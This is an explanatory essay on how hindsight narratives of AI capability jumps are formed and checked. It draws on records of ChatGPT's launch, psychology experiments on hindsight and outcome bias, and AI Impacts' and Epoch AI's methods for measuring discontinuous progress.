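# Hindsight Narratives of AI Capability Jumps and the Safety Lessons Drawn from Them

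## What a hindsight narrative is and what counts as a record from the time

Some advances in artificial intelligence have surprised the public, and a few have surprised the people who build the systems. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world-class player of the board game Go in 2016. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2025, a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek sent American technology shares down. After such an event, commentators and researchers soon settle on a short account of why the advance came when it did and whether anyone could have foreseen it. People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, often cite these accounts when they argue about how much warning to expect next time. A safety lesson is a general claim about how to reduce AI risk that relies on an account of a past event, so it can be no sounder than that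 account.

A hindsight narrative is an account that someone forms, after learning the outcome, of why an event happened and how foreseeable it was. A record from the time is a dated document made before anyone knew the outcome, or before anyone knew how much it would matter. Forecasts, research papers, training logs and emails can qualify. So can a review written on the day of a product's release, because the reviewer has seen the product but does not yet know what it will lead to.

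A hindsight narrative may be true, but it is worth checking because people who know an outcome tend to judge it more likely, or more foreseeable, than they did or would have beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and have studied it since the 1970s.

### Some technical terms

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training compute is the total calculation this takes. ChatGPT is a product that combines one or more language models with a chat window, filters and other software. OpenAI can change the models and the rest of the product separately.

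A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data or its training compute. In the simplest version the error L falls as a power of the compute C:

L = a · C^(−b)

Researchers estimate a and b from small training runs and extend the curve to larger ones. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by about 0.89, whatever the starting point. A developer can therefore estimate a model's error before building it. But the error is an average over a lot of text, and nobody can tell from the curve alone whether the finished model will pass a chemistry exam. Much of the argument over what was foreseeable in AI stems from this difference between predicting a model's average error and predicting what it will be able to do.

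Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows the main training. People rate or compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they preferred. This can turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. The change makes the model far easier to use without teaching it many new facts.

### Four things that people call a jump

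A capability jump is an advance in what AI systems can do that people describe as sudden. They use the term for changes in four different quantities.

Underlying ability, benchmark scores, access and use, and public attention are four different quantities. Underlying ability is what a model can do when someone prompts it well. Nobody observes this directly, so researchers infer it from tests and experience. A benchmark score can rise because ability rose, but also because test questions leaked into the training data or someone changed the scoring rule. Access and use depend on price, design and whether the public can use the model. Public attention is the amount of talk among journalists, investors and politicians.

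The four often change together, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can change separately. Suppose a phone maker takes a language model that has been on sale to programmers for eighteen months and adds a button for it to the phone's keyboard. The model's weights don't change, and it scores 61% on a standard exam both before and after the update. The release notes mention the button in one line, and no newspaper reports it. Within a week, the number of people using the model rises from 200,000 to 30 million. Two years later, an analyst who had only a chart of user numbers might well conclude that AI had made a breakthrough that spring, even though only access and use had changed.

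Nearly the opposite seems to have happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI employees told Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati of The Information that in earlier years usage had surged with every big upgrade to the underlying model. Later the chatbot kept gaining users, but most of them no longer seemed to care about improvements in its intelligence. These are the impressions of a few unnamed employees, reported without measurements, but they suggest that even inside the company, growth in use had become a poor guide to growth in ability.

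### "It was bound to happen" and "nobody saw it coming"

People tend to describe an AI advance in one of two ways, and sometimes in both. Some say it was inevitable and that the trend was plain to anybody paying attention. Others say it came without warning and surprised the experts.

The inevitability story has been studied more. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) presents a codebook for identifying passages in news articles that might bias a reader, and hindsight bias is one of its nine entries. Signs of it include phrases such as "it was inevitable" and "anyone could have seen this coming". A subtler sign is quoting early warnings selectively and leaving out the uncertainty of the period. The codebook exempts a writer who reports that analysts disagreed at the time, gives the reasons on each side, and adds that the critics turned out to be right.

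The definition is hard to apply consistently. Two trained annotators read 50 articles for Fettach and De Bie. They agreed more on whether an article contained a hindsight claim than on any other entry in the codebook (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed least on which words carried the claim, with an overlap of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are rough because there were so few articles, but they fit the common experience of finishing an article with the feeling that the outcome had been obvious all along and being unable to point to the sentence that created it.

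The codebook has no entry for "nobody saw it coming", though that story can mislead as badly as calling an event inevitable. If well-informed people gave an event a 20% chance and it then happened, calling it inevitable treats that chance as nearly 100%, while saying that nobody saw it coming treats it as zero. Both accounts leave out that informed people thought the event possible but somewhat unlikely. A single dated forecast is enough to refute the claim that nobody saw it coming, but one lucky guess among hundreds would hardly show that the event was foreseeable.

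It also matters what people were surprised by. On the third anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) set the launch announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, beside interviews that OpenAI staff gave in early 2023. In one of them, John Schulman, a co-founder, recalled that he had expected people to find ChatGPT intuitive and had expected it to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the mainstream. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal said the amount of use surprised everyone. Both were talking about use and attention, so neither remark is evidence that the model's ability had surprised the people who trained it. A retelling that shortens their remarks to "even OpenAI was surprised" suggests that it had.

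### Ranking the records

Historians generally trust a document more the closer its author was to the event. When the claim is that the event was foreseeable, it matters just as much whether the document states an expectation specific enough to turn out wrong.

Scored forecasts do best on both counts. A forecaster gives a probability that a specified event will happen by a specified date, somebody else keeps the statement, and a rule agreed in advance scores it against the outcome. Under one common rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 20% gets a penalty of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and one who gave it 90% gets 0.01. The weakness of scored forecasts is coverage, because somebody has to think of each question beforehand. A forecasting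 site may hold hundreds of predictions about exam scores and none about how many people would try a free chatbot. Loose wording is also a problem, because the judges must then decide after the event what the question meant.

Dated papers and training logs are good evidence of what researchers had measured by a certain day, but much poorer evidence of what they expected, which a reader usually has to infer. These records are also incomplete, because researchers are more likely to write up runs that worked than runs that failed. Companies keep most of their logs private, so a result may have been known inside a laboratory for months before the date on the paper.

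Internal bets and emails can be franker than anything written for publication, but outsiders seldom see the originals. For example, two published accounts differ on the wager at OpenAI over how many people would try ChatGPT. A passage from The Atlantic, which Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, citing one employee. The highest guess was 100,000. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a poll on Slack in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues dismissed a suggestion of a million as wildly optimistic.

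The accounts may describe two different wagers. If they describe the same one, they conflict on the key question of whether anyone at OpenAI predicted the million users that ChatGPT reached within five days. The original messages would settle this, but only retellings are public. Both accounts do support the more modest claim that most of the staff who guessed were far too low.

Release-day reviews and announcements survive well because they are public, and they show what an event looked like before it became famous. Being public is also their main defect, since a company announcing a product has reasons both to excite people and to lower expectations, and can do both at once. On launch day Altman wrote that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal, i think", and he also called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations. He gave no number or date. A later writer can quote the first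 remark as evidence that OpenAI knew what was coming, or the second as evidence that it had no idea. Independent reviewers have less reason to promote the product, but they may have used it for only a few hours.

Interviews given months later rank last. They are hindsight narratives by people who were there, and they are useful because participants often know about motives and arguments that nobody wrote down. But the speakers also know how things turned out, which can alter how they interpret earlier events. Before the launch, OpenAI had shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives of the staff. Two years afterwards, OpenAI researcher Liam Fedus told The Verge that about 10% of them, or roughly five people, had used it every day, though he could not recall exact figures. At the time this looked like one more reason for doubt, but the team later saw it as an early sign of staying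 power.

Interviews can also differ on why people acted as they did. Forbes, in a passage that Willison quotes, reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had shelved the chatbot the previous autumn in favour of specialised tools, then changed their minds in November when those tools failed to catch on internally. Staff who spoke to The Verge described a debate over whether to narrow the product, and said Schulman argued for keeping it broad and made the final decision to launch. The two accounts may be compatible, but they would support rather different lessons about how a company decides to release a new system.

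Records of every kind are more likely to become public if they turned out to be right, because the people who wrote them like to bring them up and journalists like to print them. A correct prediction in an old email is therefore weak evidence of foresight unless we know how many other predictions its author made.

### When the later account knows more

A later account is sometimes better than a record from the time, because it can include truths that nobody could have known then. The philosopher Arthur Danto gave the classic argument for this in the 1960s, and the philosophy paper *What did Danto show?* restates it while disputing some of the conclusions that others have drawn from it. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows every event as it happens and writes everything down. Even this chronicler could not have recorded in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the length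 of the war still lay in the future. Similarly, the 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, laid the ground for today's chatbots, but nobody could have established that at the time. The transformer's inventors had tested it mainly on translation.

*What did Danto show?* distinguishes two reasons why an explanation may have to wait. Sometimes the facts that would make it true do not exist yet, as with the war. Other times the facts are all there, but observers lack the concept they need. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and missed the signs all around them that a glacier had been there. Darwin later wrote that the evidence was as plain as that left by a house fire. An old training log might likewise contain the evidence for a scaling law that nobody thought to plot when the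 run finished.

In such cases more information from the time would not have helped, since even a complete archive would lack the explanation. The paper plays down the practical importance of this, on the grounds that everyone already knows explanations may have to wait. But this limit on what records can show is useful to anyone checking an account of an AI advance. Records from the time are the best evidence of what people expected, but not necessarily of what caused the advance. An account written years later may be right about the cause even if its author is wrong to add that everyone should have known.

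### Three questions for any account

A hindsight narrative usually combines three questions that need to be answered separately: whether there was a jump, whether it was foreseeable, and what caused it.

Whether there was a jump depends on which of the four quantities someone is measuring and how its rise compares with the earlier trend, which researchers can express in years of progress at the old rate. Whether the jump was foreseeable also depends on the observer. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review of how wholes come to have properties that their parts lack, lists discontinuities among the objective characteristics of such systems and unpredictability among the subjective ones. The same division suits AI, because specialists can expect a sharp break in a curve, and even a smooth curve can astonish people who had never seen it. A claim about whether a jump was foreseeable therefore needs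 to specify by whom, on what date, and from which information.

Fettach and De Bie warn their annotators against confusing a claim that one thing led to another with a claim that people should have predicted the result, and a writer can defend either without the other. A causal claim also depends on the comparison behind it. Asking what caused ChatGPT can mean asking why it appeared in 2022 and not in 2020, which is a question about models and training methods, or why it came from OpenAI and not from Google, which is a question about how the two companies decided what to release. A correct answer to one of these questions may not answer the other.

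## How knowing the outcome changes memory and judgement

Someone who now says that ChatGPT was bound to succeed may have thought so in 2022, or may think so only because they know that it did. Psychologists try to distinguish these cases by comparing the estimates people make with and without knowing the outcome.

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of this research, distinguishes three components of the bias. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement, as when a person who gave an event a 30% chance recalls having said 50%. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, and foreseeability is the belief that one knew beforehand that it would. One can occur without the others. For example, a researcher might remember her own low forecast accurately but still decide that the event had been inevitable and that she was slow to see it.

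Experimenters measure hindsight bias in two main ways. In a memory design, people make an estimate before an event and try to recall it afterwards. In a hypothetical design, one group learns the outcome and is asked to answer as if it did not know, while another group answers without learning it. Only the memory design can test whether people misremember their forecasts, because participants in the hypothetical design have no earlier estimate to recall.

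### The Gurkha war and Nixon's travels

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the classic hypothetical-design experiment. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The passage included evidence favouring each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the British officers became cautious only after some bad defeats.

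Five groups of 20 students read the passage. One group saw only the passage. For each of the other four, Fischhoff added a final sentence that presented a different one of four possible outcomes as true, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

| Outcome | Average estimate with no ending | Average estimate after reading that this outcome happened |
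|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Every estimate rose, including those for the three outcomes that never happened. But the 23.4-point rise for a British victory was the largest Fischhoff found. He made 24 such comparisons using four events, and the estimate rose in all of them, by an average of 10.8 points.

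The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. In a second class, students who read that the British had won rated the officers' late caution 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Anyone who searches old AI papers for early signs of ChatGPT is susceptible to the same effect, because the passages that fit the outcome now stand out.

None of this proves that the students made a mistake, since an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn that has produced two red balls and two blue ones. If the next ball is blue, it is right to raise one's estimate of the chance of drawing blue. The mistake is to think one would have made the higher estimate before the draw.

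Fischhoff tested for that error in a second experiment, in which 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave that outcome a higher probability than uninformed students had in 13 of 16 comparisons, and the average difference was 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome tried to guess the answers of others who did not, and they overshot by 8.7 points. The third result is a reason to be careful about claiming that experts "should have seen" an advance coming, because people who know the outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was.

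The Gurkha passage showed almost no hindsight effect in the second experiment. Students who read that the British had won, and tried to ignore it, gave that outcome a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from students who had read no ending. Fischhoff attributed this result to sampling error.

Fischhoff and Beyth studied memory directly, using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. They asked students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, without telling them that their memory would be tested later. Weeks or months afterward, the students had to reproduce their estimates and then say which events they believed had happened.

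About two-thirds of the students erred mostly in the expected direction, remembering higher numbers than they had given for events they thought had happened and lower numbers for the rest. Most of the effect came from events they thought had happened, for which 67% of students showed the bias when the two sessions were about two weeks apart and 84% did when the gap was three to six months. For events they thought had not happened, 57% showed the bias, which could easily be chance.

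The students had met some real surprises. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. But judged by the probabilities they remembered giving, almost none of the unlikely events had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that this hinders learning. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having said 50%. He may resolve to prepare better for events that look 50% likely, and will be unprepared again the next time a 30% event happens.

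People can also misdate a change of mind. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which participants made repeated estimates while a sequence of events unfolded and afterwards tried to recreate those estimates. They recalled the pattern of their growing confidence quite well but placed each increase too early. The sequence lasted less than a minute, so applying the result to years of AI research is a stretch. But a scientist who came round to large language models in 2022 and remembers doing so in 2020 would be making the same kind of mistake.

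### A mixed replication record

Hindsight bias, which textbooks often describe as robust, is smaller and less regular than its reputation suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It also found that questions about almanac facts, which are common in these experiments, can produce unusually large effects.

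Recent attempts to repeat the early experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, with an average effect size, d, of 0.60. This means that the informed and uninformed groups differed by 0.6 of a standard deviation. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge scientific findings once they know the result. The repeat had 608 participants and an average d of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, a page in an online atlas of replications.

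In *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between the judgements of people who knew the outcome and those who did not. Pooling all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12. (The printed confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on 0.12, so one of the figures may be a misprint.) If the estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that about 73% of informed people give a higher estimate than the average uninformed person. With a d of 0.12 the share is about 55%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

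The two samples differed in nationality and size. A smaller sample makes a weak effect harder to detect, but 431 people should have been enough to detect an effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues found. Size alone therefore probably does not explain the conflict. The choice of event may also matter, since the Gurkha passage had little effect in Fischhoff's second experiment. These are guesses, and the published results do not show which is right.

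FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the atlas page for Fischhoff's paper, lists two failed replications and one successful one. The second failure, by Pinto in 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms. It is probably an earlier report of the Brazilian project, since a Leonardo Restani Seda Pinto co-wrote *Inaction Inertia Effect* (Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), another replication study in Brazil. If so, there is one failure and one success. Both teams used a hypothetical design, so neither result is strong evidence about whether people misremember forecasts they really made.

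### When surprise reverses the effect

People sometimes find an event less foreseeable after it has happened. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, Groß and Bayen (2021) played 16 everyday stories without endings, on topics such as health, travel and romance, to 46 younger and 45 older adults. Participants rated how well they could predict the outcome and how far the circumstances already determined it, and said how well or badly they expected things to turn out. They then heard the stories again with a good or bad ending, rated how predictable and how determined the outcome had been, and tried to recall their original expectations.

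After learning the outcome, participants rated it on average 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had before, on scales from 0 to 100. Yet they remembered their earlier expectations as 7.2 points closer to the outcome than they had been. This memory shift was larger in the older group, but the drops in foreseeability and inevitability were about the same in both age groups.

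Groß and Bayen discuss several explanations. People may protect themselves from blame by thinking that they could not have seen a bad result coming, which would explain why both falls were larger after bad endings. But most participants had also expected things to go well, so bad endings may have surprised them. The stories also gave no reason for their endings, and without a reason it is hard to see an outcome as inevitable.

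Hindsight bias about AI may depend most on whether people can explain what happened. Roese and Vohs report that a surprising outcome can increase the bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation for it. This suggests that the two common stories about AI advances could appear in sequence. People would tend to say that nobody saw it coming just after a shock such as AlphaGo's victory, and the same people might say that it was bound to happen once an explanation had spread. No study seems to have followed the same people through an AI event to test this.

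According to Roese and Vohs, people who had some control over a disappointing result tend to call it unforeseeable, while bystanders tend to claim they knew it would happen. A company whose product has done harm and a commentator who had no part in it could therefore give sincere but opposite accounts of how foreseeable the harm was.

### Judging decisions by their results

Hindsight bias affects people's sense of how likely an event seemed beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known at the time. A driver who parks on a hill without the handbrake is equally careless whether or not the car rolls into somebody, but people blame the driver more if it does.

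Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, looked for this bias in how people respond to hospital accidents. They recruited 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Each participant read about three incidents, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, and the findings of an investigation into each. The events and findings were the same for everyone, and only the patient's outcome varied. Each participant read about one patient who suffered little or no harm, one who suffered severe harm and one who died.

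Participants held the staff more responsible when the patient died (an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale) than when there was little or no harm (2.99). They also thought an investigation more important (4.73 compared with 4.09). Their ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed close to 4 whatever happened to the patient.

Participants then chose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive. Forty of the 212 participants (19%) chose a punitive one when there was little or no harm, and 62 (29%) did so after a death. A combined score for how much their choices addressed the system instead of individuals was only slightly lower after a death, and the difference was not statistically significant. Knowing the outcome seems to have made participants somewhat more likely to recommend punishment without changing their other recommendations very much.

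Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. Their figures support only the narrower claim that experts blamed staff less than the public did overall, and a generally lenient judge can still be swayed by outcomes. Among the 41 experts, the number who chose a punitive recommendation rose from six to ten when the patient died, a proportionally larger rise than among the public (25 to 34). With so few experts, a difference of four people is weak evidence either way.

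An earlier and much smaller study suggests how this can happen inside a review. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) had groups of doctors discuss a psychiatric case and revealed the outcome halfway through. In preliminary results from ten participants, the doctors did not change the treatment plan they favoured. But those who learned that the patient had killed someone began to stress parts of the case letter about danger to others that they had paid less attention to before. Those who learned that nothing bad had happened thought much better of the original plan.

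In the hospital experiment, only chance separated a harmless incident from a fatal one, so investigators could learn the same lessons from both. An organisation that investigates only the worst outcomes will miss the lessons of incidents that happened to end well, and it may write harsher recommendations for the incidents it does examine. Reviews of AI failures could have the same problems if they covered only the failures that did damage. Outside an experiment, though, a terrible outcome can be a sign of a more serious fault, so it would be a mistake to ignore outcomes altogether.

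### Remedies that researchers have tested

Warning people about hindsight bias does not get rid of it. The dissertation *I knew it all along* cites a 1977 study in which Fischhoff told participants about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but they still showed it.

Asking people to "consider the opposite" by explaining how things could have turned out differently has worked better. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned which of several diagnoses was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. These physicians showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some.

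The exercise can backfire if it involves too many alternatives. People who try to think of ten ways an event might not have happened find it hard, and they tend to take the difficulty as a sign that the event was inevitable. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend two or three alternatives at most. Imagining a different result tends to weaken the bias, but dwelling on a single cause that would have changed the result can strengthen it, because it supplies a neat explanation of what did happen. One example of dwelling on a single cause is the thought that Google would have won the chatbot race if it had released its model first.

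Making a forecast does not by itself protect the forecaster's memory of it. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked 64 students who had made no predictions about Nixon's trips what they would have predicted. A little over 60% of them showed hindsight bias, about the same share as among students trying to recall forecasts they had made. A written forecast helps only if somebody looks it up, so research practices that guard against hindsight bias depend on keeping the original forecast.

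Scientists often recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and methods before they see the results, partly as a defence against hindsight bias. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tested this with 351 people presenting posters at scientific conferences. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that presenters who had preregistered their studies found their results about as expected as the others did (the correlation was −0.01). Blank and his colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. But they measured how expected the results seemed to the presenters afterwards, which cannot show whether the presenters correctly remembered their earlier expectations.

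The evidence on expertise is mixed too. An early meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller hindsight bias, but a later one with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise found no relation. Roese and Vohs suggest that frequent, clear feedback protects experts from the bias. Weather forecasters and chess players get this kind of feedback, but political experts mostly do not.

### Experts looking back on AI

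There seem to be no direct experiments on AI researchers. The closest evidence is about doctors, safety investigators and scientists presenting their own work. Most of the other evidence comes from students reading about events in which they had no stake.

Hindsight bias may be stronger when experts look back on AI. They often look back years after the event, and both the Nixon study and later work that Roese and Vohs review found more bias after longer delays. They have also heard the accepted explanation of the event many times, and a good explanation makes an outcome seem more inevitable. AI forecasters also get slow and ambiguous feedback, because a prediction about what models will be able to do in ten years may take that long to check, and people may then argue about whether it came true.

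Experts may, however, show less hindsight bias than students do. Those who thought carefully about a forecast may remember it better than students remember numbers on a questionnaire, and those who published it can look it up. Some experts also helped build the systems in question, which could lead them to understate how foreseeable a bad result was.

The laboratory work therefore gives no standard correction for an expert's memory. If a researcher says that in 2019 she gave an advance a 60% chance of arriving by 2023, subtracting 10.8 points would not reliably recover her actual forecast. It may have been 60% or 20%, and only something she wrote in 2019 could show which.

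## How to measure whether a jump took place

Memory is an unreliable record of what people expected, but a trend in dated measurements does not depend on it. If shipping companies recorded how fast their ships crossed the Atlantic, anybody can later calculate how quickly speeds were rising and how far a new ship exceeded the trend. The calculation still involves choices, and knowing that the ship became famous may influence them.

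### Years ahead of the trend

The research group AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies improve abruptly, as a guide to whether AI might. It measures a discontinuity as progress ahead of the earlier trend, in years of progress at the earlier rate. To find its size, D, a researcher extends the old trend to the date when it would have reached the new value, then subtracts the date when that value actually appeared:

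D = (date when the old trend would have reached the new value) − (actual date)

If the trend is a straight line, this becomes

D = (y_new − y_last) / r − (t_new − t_last)

where y_last and t_last are the value and date of the previous record, y_new and t_new are those of the new one, and r is the earlier rate of progress per year. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units amount to 100 years of progress, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

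AI Impacts (2019) estimates r as the average progress between the first and last points of the earlier trend. It reconsiders the trend's shape at each new point, because a series that looked like a straight line at one date may look exponential a few years later.

If nothing improves for a hundred years and then a hundred years' worth of progress arrives at once, D is zero. Many people would call that a jump, but D measures only whether progress came early.

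### AlexNet

ImageNet was an annual contest in which computer programs labelled photographs. A neural network called AlexNet won in 2012, and many histories of modern AI treat its victory as a turning point. The best program had mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, while every other team in 2012 mislabelled at least a quarter.

Before AlexNet, the raw error rate was falling by about 2.4 percentage points a year. AlexNet's error rate was 9.4 points lower than the 2011 result, which is 3.9 years of progress at that pace. Only one year had passed, so the discontinuity is 2.9 years ahead of the trend.

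A fall of one percentage point in the error rate does not always represent the same amount of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* points out that going from 50% to 49% is probably easier than going from 2% to 1%. It therefore repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which counts every halving equally, and with the inverse of the error rate, which is the average number of images per mistake.

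| Scale | Improvement, 2010 to 2011 | Improvement, 2011 to 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 years |
| Inverse of error | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 years |

The same three contest results therefore put AlexNet about three, four or six years ahead of the trend, depending on the scale used. AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the inverse more plausible than the raw rate, but the data don't show which of them is right. Claims about how far ahead of its time a Go program was also depend on the choice of rating scale.

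All three answers fall below ten years, the smallest discontinuity that AI Impacts counts as substantial. But the raw error rate could not have shown a ten-year discontinuity in 2012, however good AlexNet was. At 2.4 points a year, the error rate would have fallen from 25.8% in 2011 to zero in 10.75 years, so even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years early.

The earlier trend also consists of only two points, so the estimated rate depends entirely on how much better the 2011 winner was than the 2010 winner. With AlexNet's score unchanged, the discontinuity on the raw scale would have been 1.5 years if the 2011 winner had mislabelled 24.8% of the images instead of 25.8%, and 27.5 years if it had mislabelled 27.8%. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". AlexNet improved on the previous winner several times as much as that winner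 had improved on its predecessor, but the contest had only existed since 2010, so its results are not enough to tell whether such a gain was unusual for the field over a longer period.

### A search for sudden progress

AlexNet was one case in a much larger investigation by AI Impacts. The organization collected about ninety suggested examples of abrupt progress by asking people on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching online for images of graphs showing abrupt changes. It then studied 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of transatlantic messages.

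Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least 100 years. Many of these trends were so sparse or irregular that a new point far off the line was not very surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that did "robust". Ten events produced a robust discontinuity of more than 100 years.

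| Event | What it improved | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
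| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| The Paris Gun of the First World War | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
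| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a discontinuity of this kind. AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain one, so this share is not an estimate of how often technologies in general jump. AI Impacts describes it as a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends. Even in this sample, several famous advances produced no such discontinuity. Penicillin produced none of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis, and the ratings of the best chess programs showed none between 1984 and 2018.

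Whether an invention counts as a jump can depend as much on the metric as on the invention. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a message of more than about 1,400 words, a ship was faster. The cable was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend for short messages but perhaps no advance for long ones. Nuclear weapons were far ahead of the trend in energy per weight but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar.

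The measured size of a jump can also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. The figure of about 400 years for the Great Eastern comes from assuming that ship sizes grow linearly or exponentially. British warships, which Grace uses as a proxy for ships in general, had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve. If the Great Eastern belongs on that curve, it was only 11 or 13 years early. A writer can therefore make the ship look sudden or inevitable by choosing the curve. The only way to prevent this is to choose the shape before looking at the new point, or at least to report the result for each plausible shape.

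### Many tests on one scale

Chess ratings cover decades, but most tests of language models become useless within a few years. At first every model fails a new benchmark, and before long the best ones get nearly everything right, so there may be too few results in between to establish a trend. A scoring rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers may also create an apparent jump.

Benchmarks are useful for only a short time, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links many of them. If two models were never tested on the same benchmark, the method can compare them through a third model that was tested on the benchmarks used for each. Most of the team worked at the research group Epoch AI, and Google DeepMind funded the work.

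The method assumes that the score of a model m on a benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 2, a model scores 73% when its capability is half a unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is one unit above, and 98% when it is two units above. Equal steps in capability raise the score less and less near the top, so progress on an almost solved benchmark can appear to stall.

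Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then fitted a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, to reproduce the scores as closely as possible. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the capability of the best available models had risen by about 0.55 units a year since 2023 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, a model 0.1 units above the trend is about two months ahead of it.

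On this scale, the step from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by it. That comparison uses a version of the analysis that includes older data, in which Ho and colleagues put an early 2020s version of GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, at 2.61.

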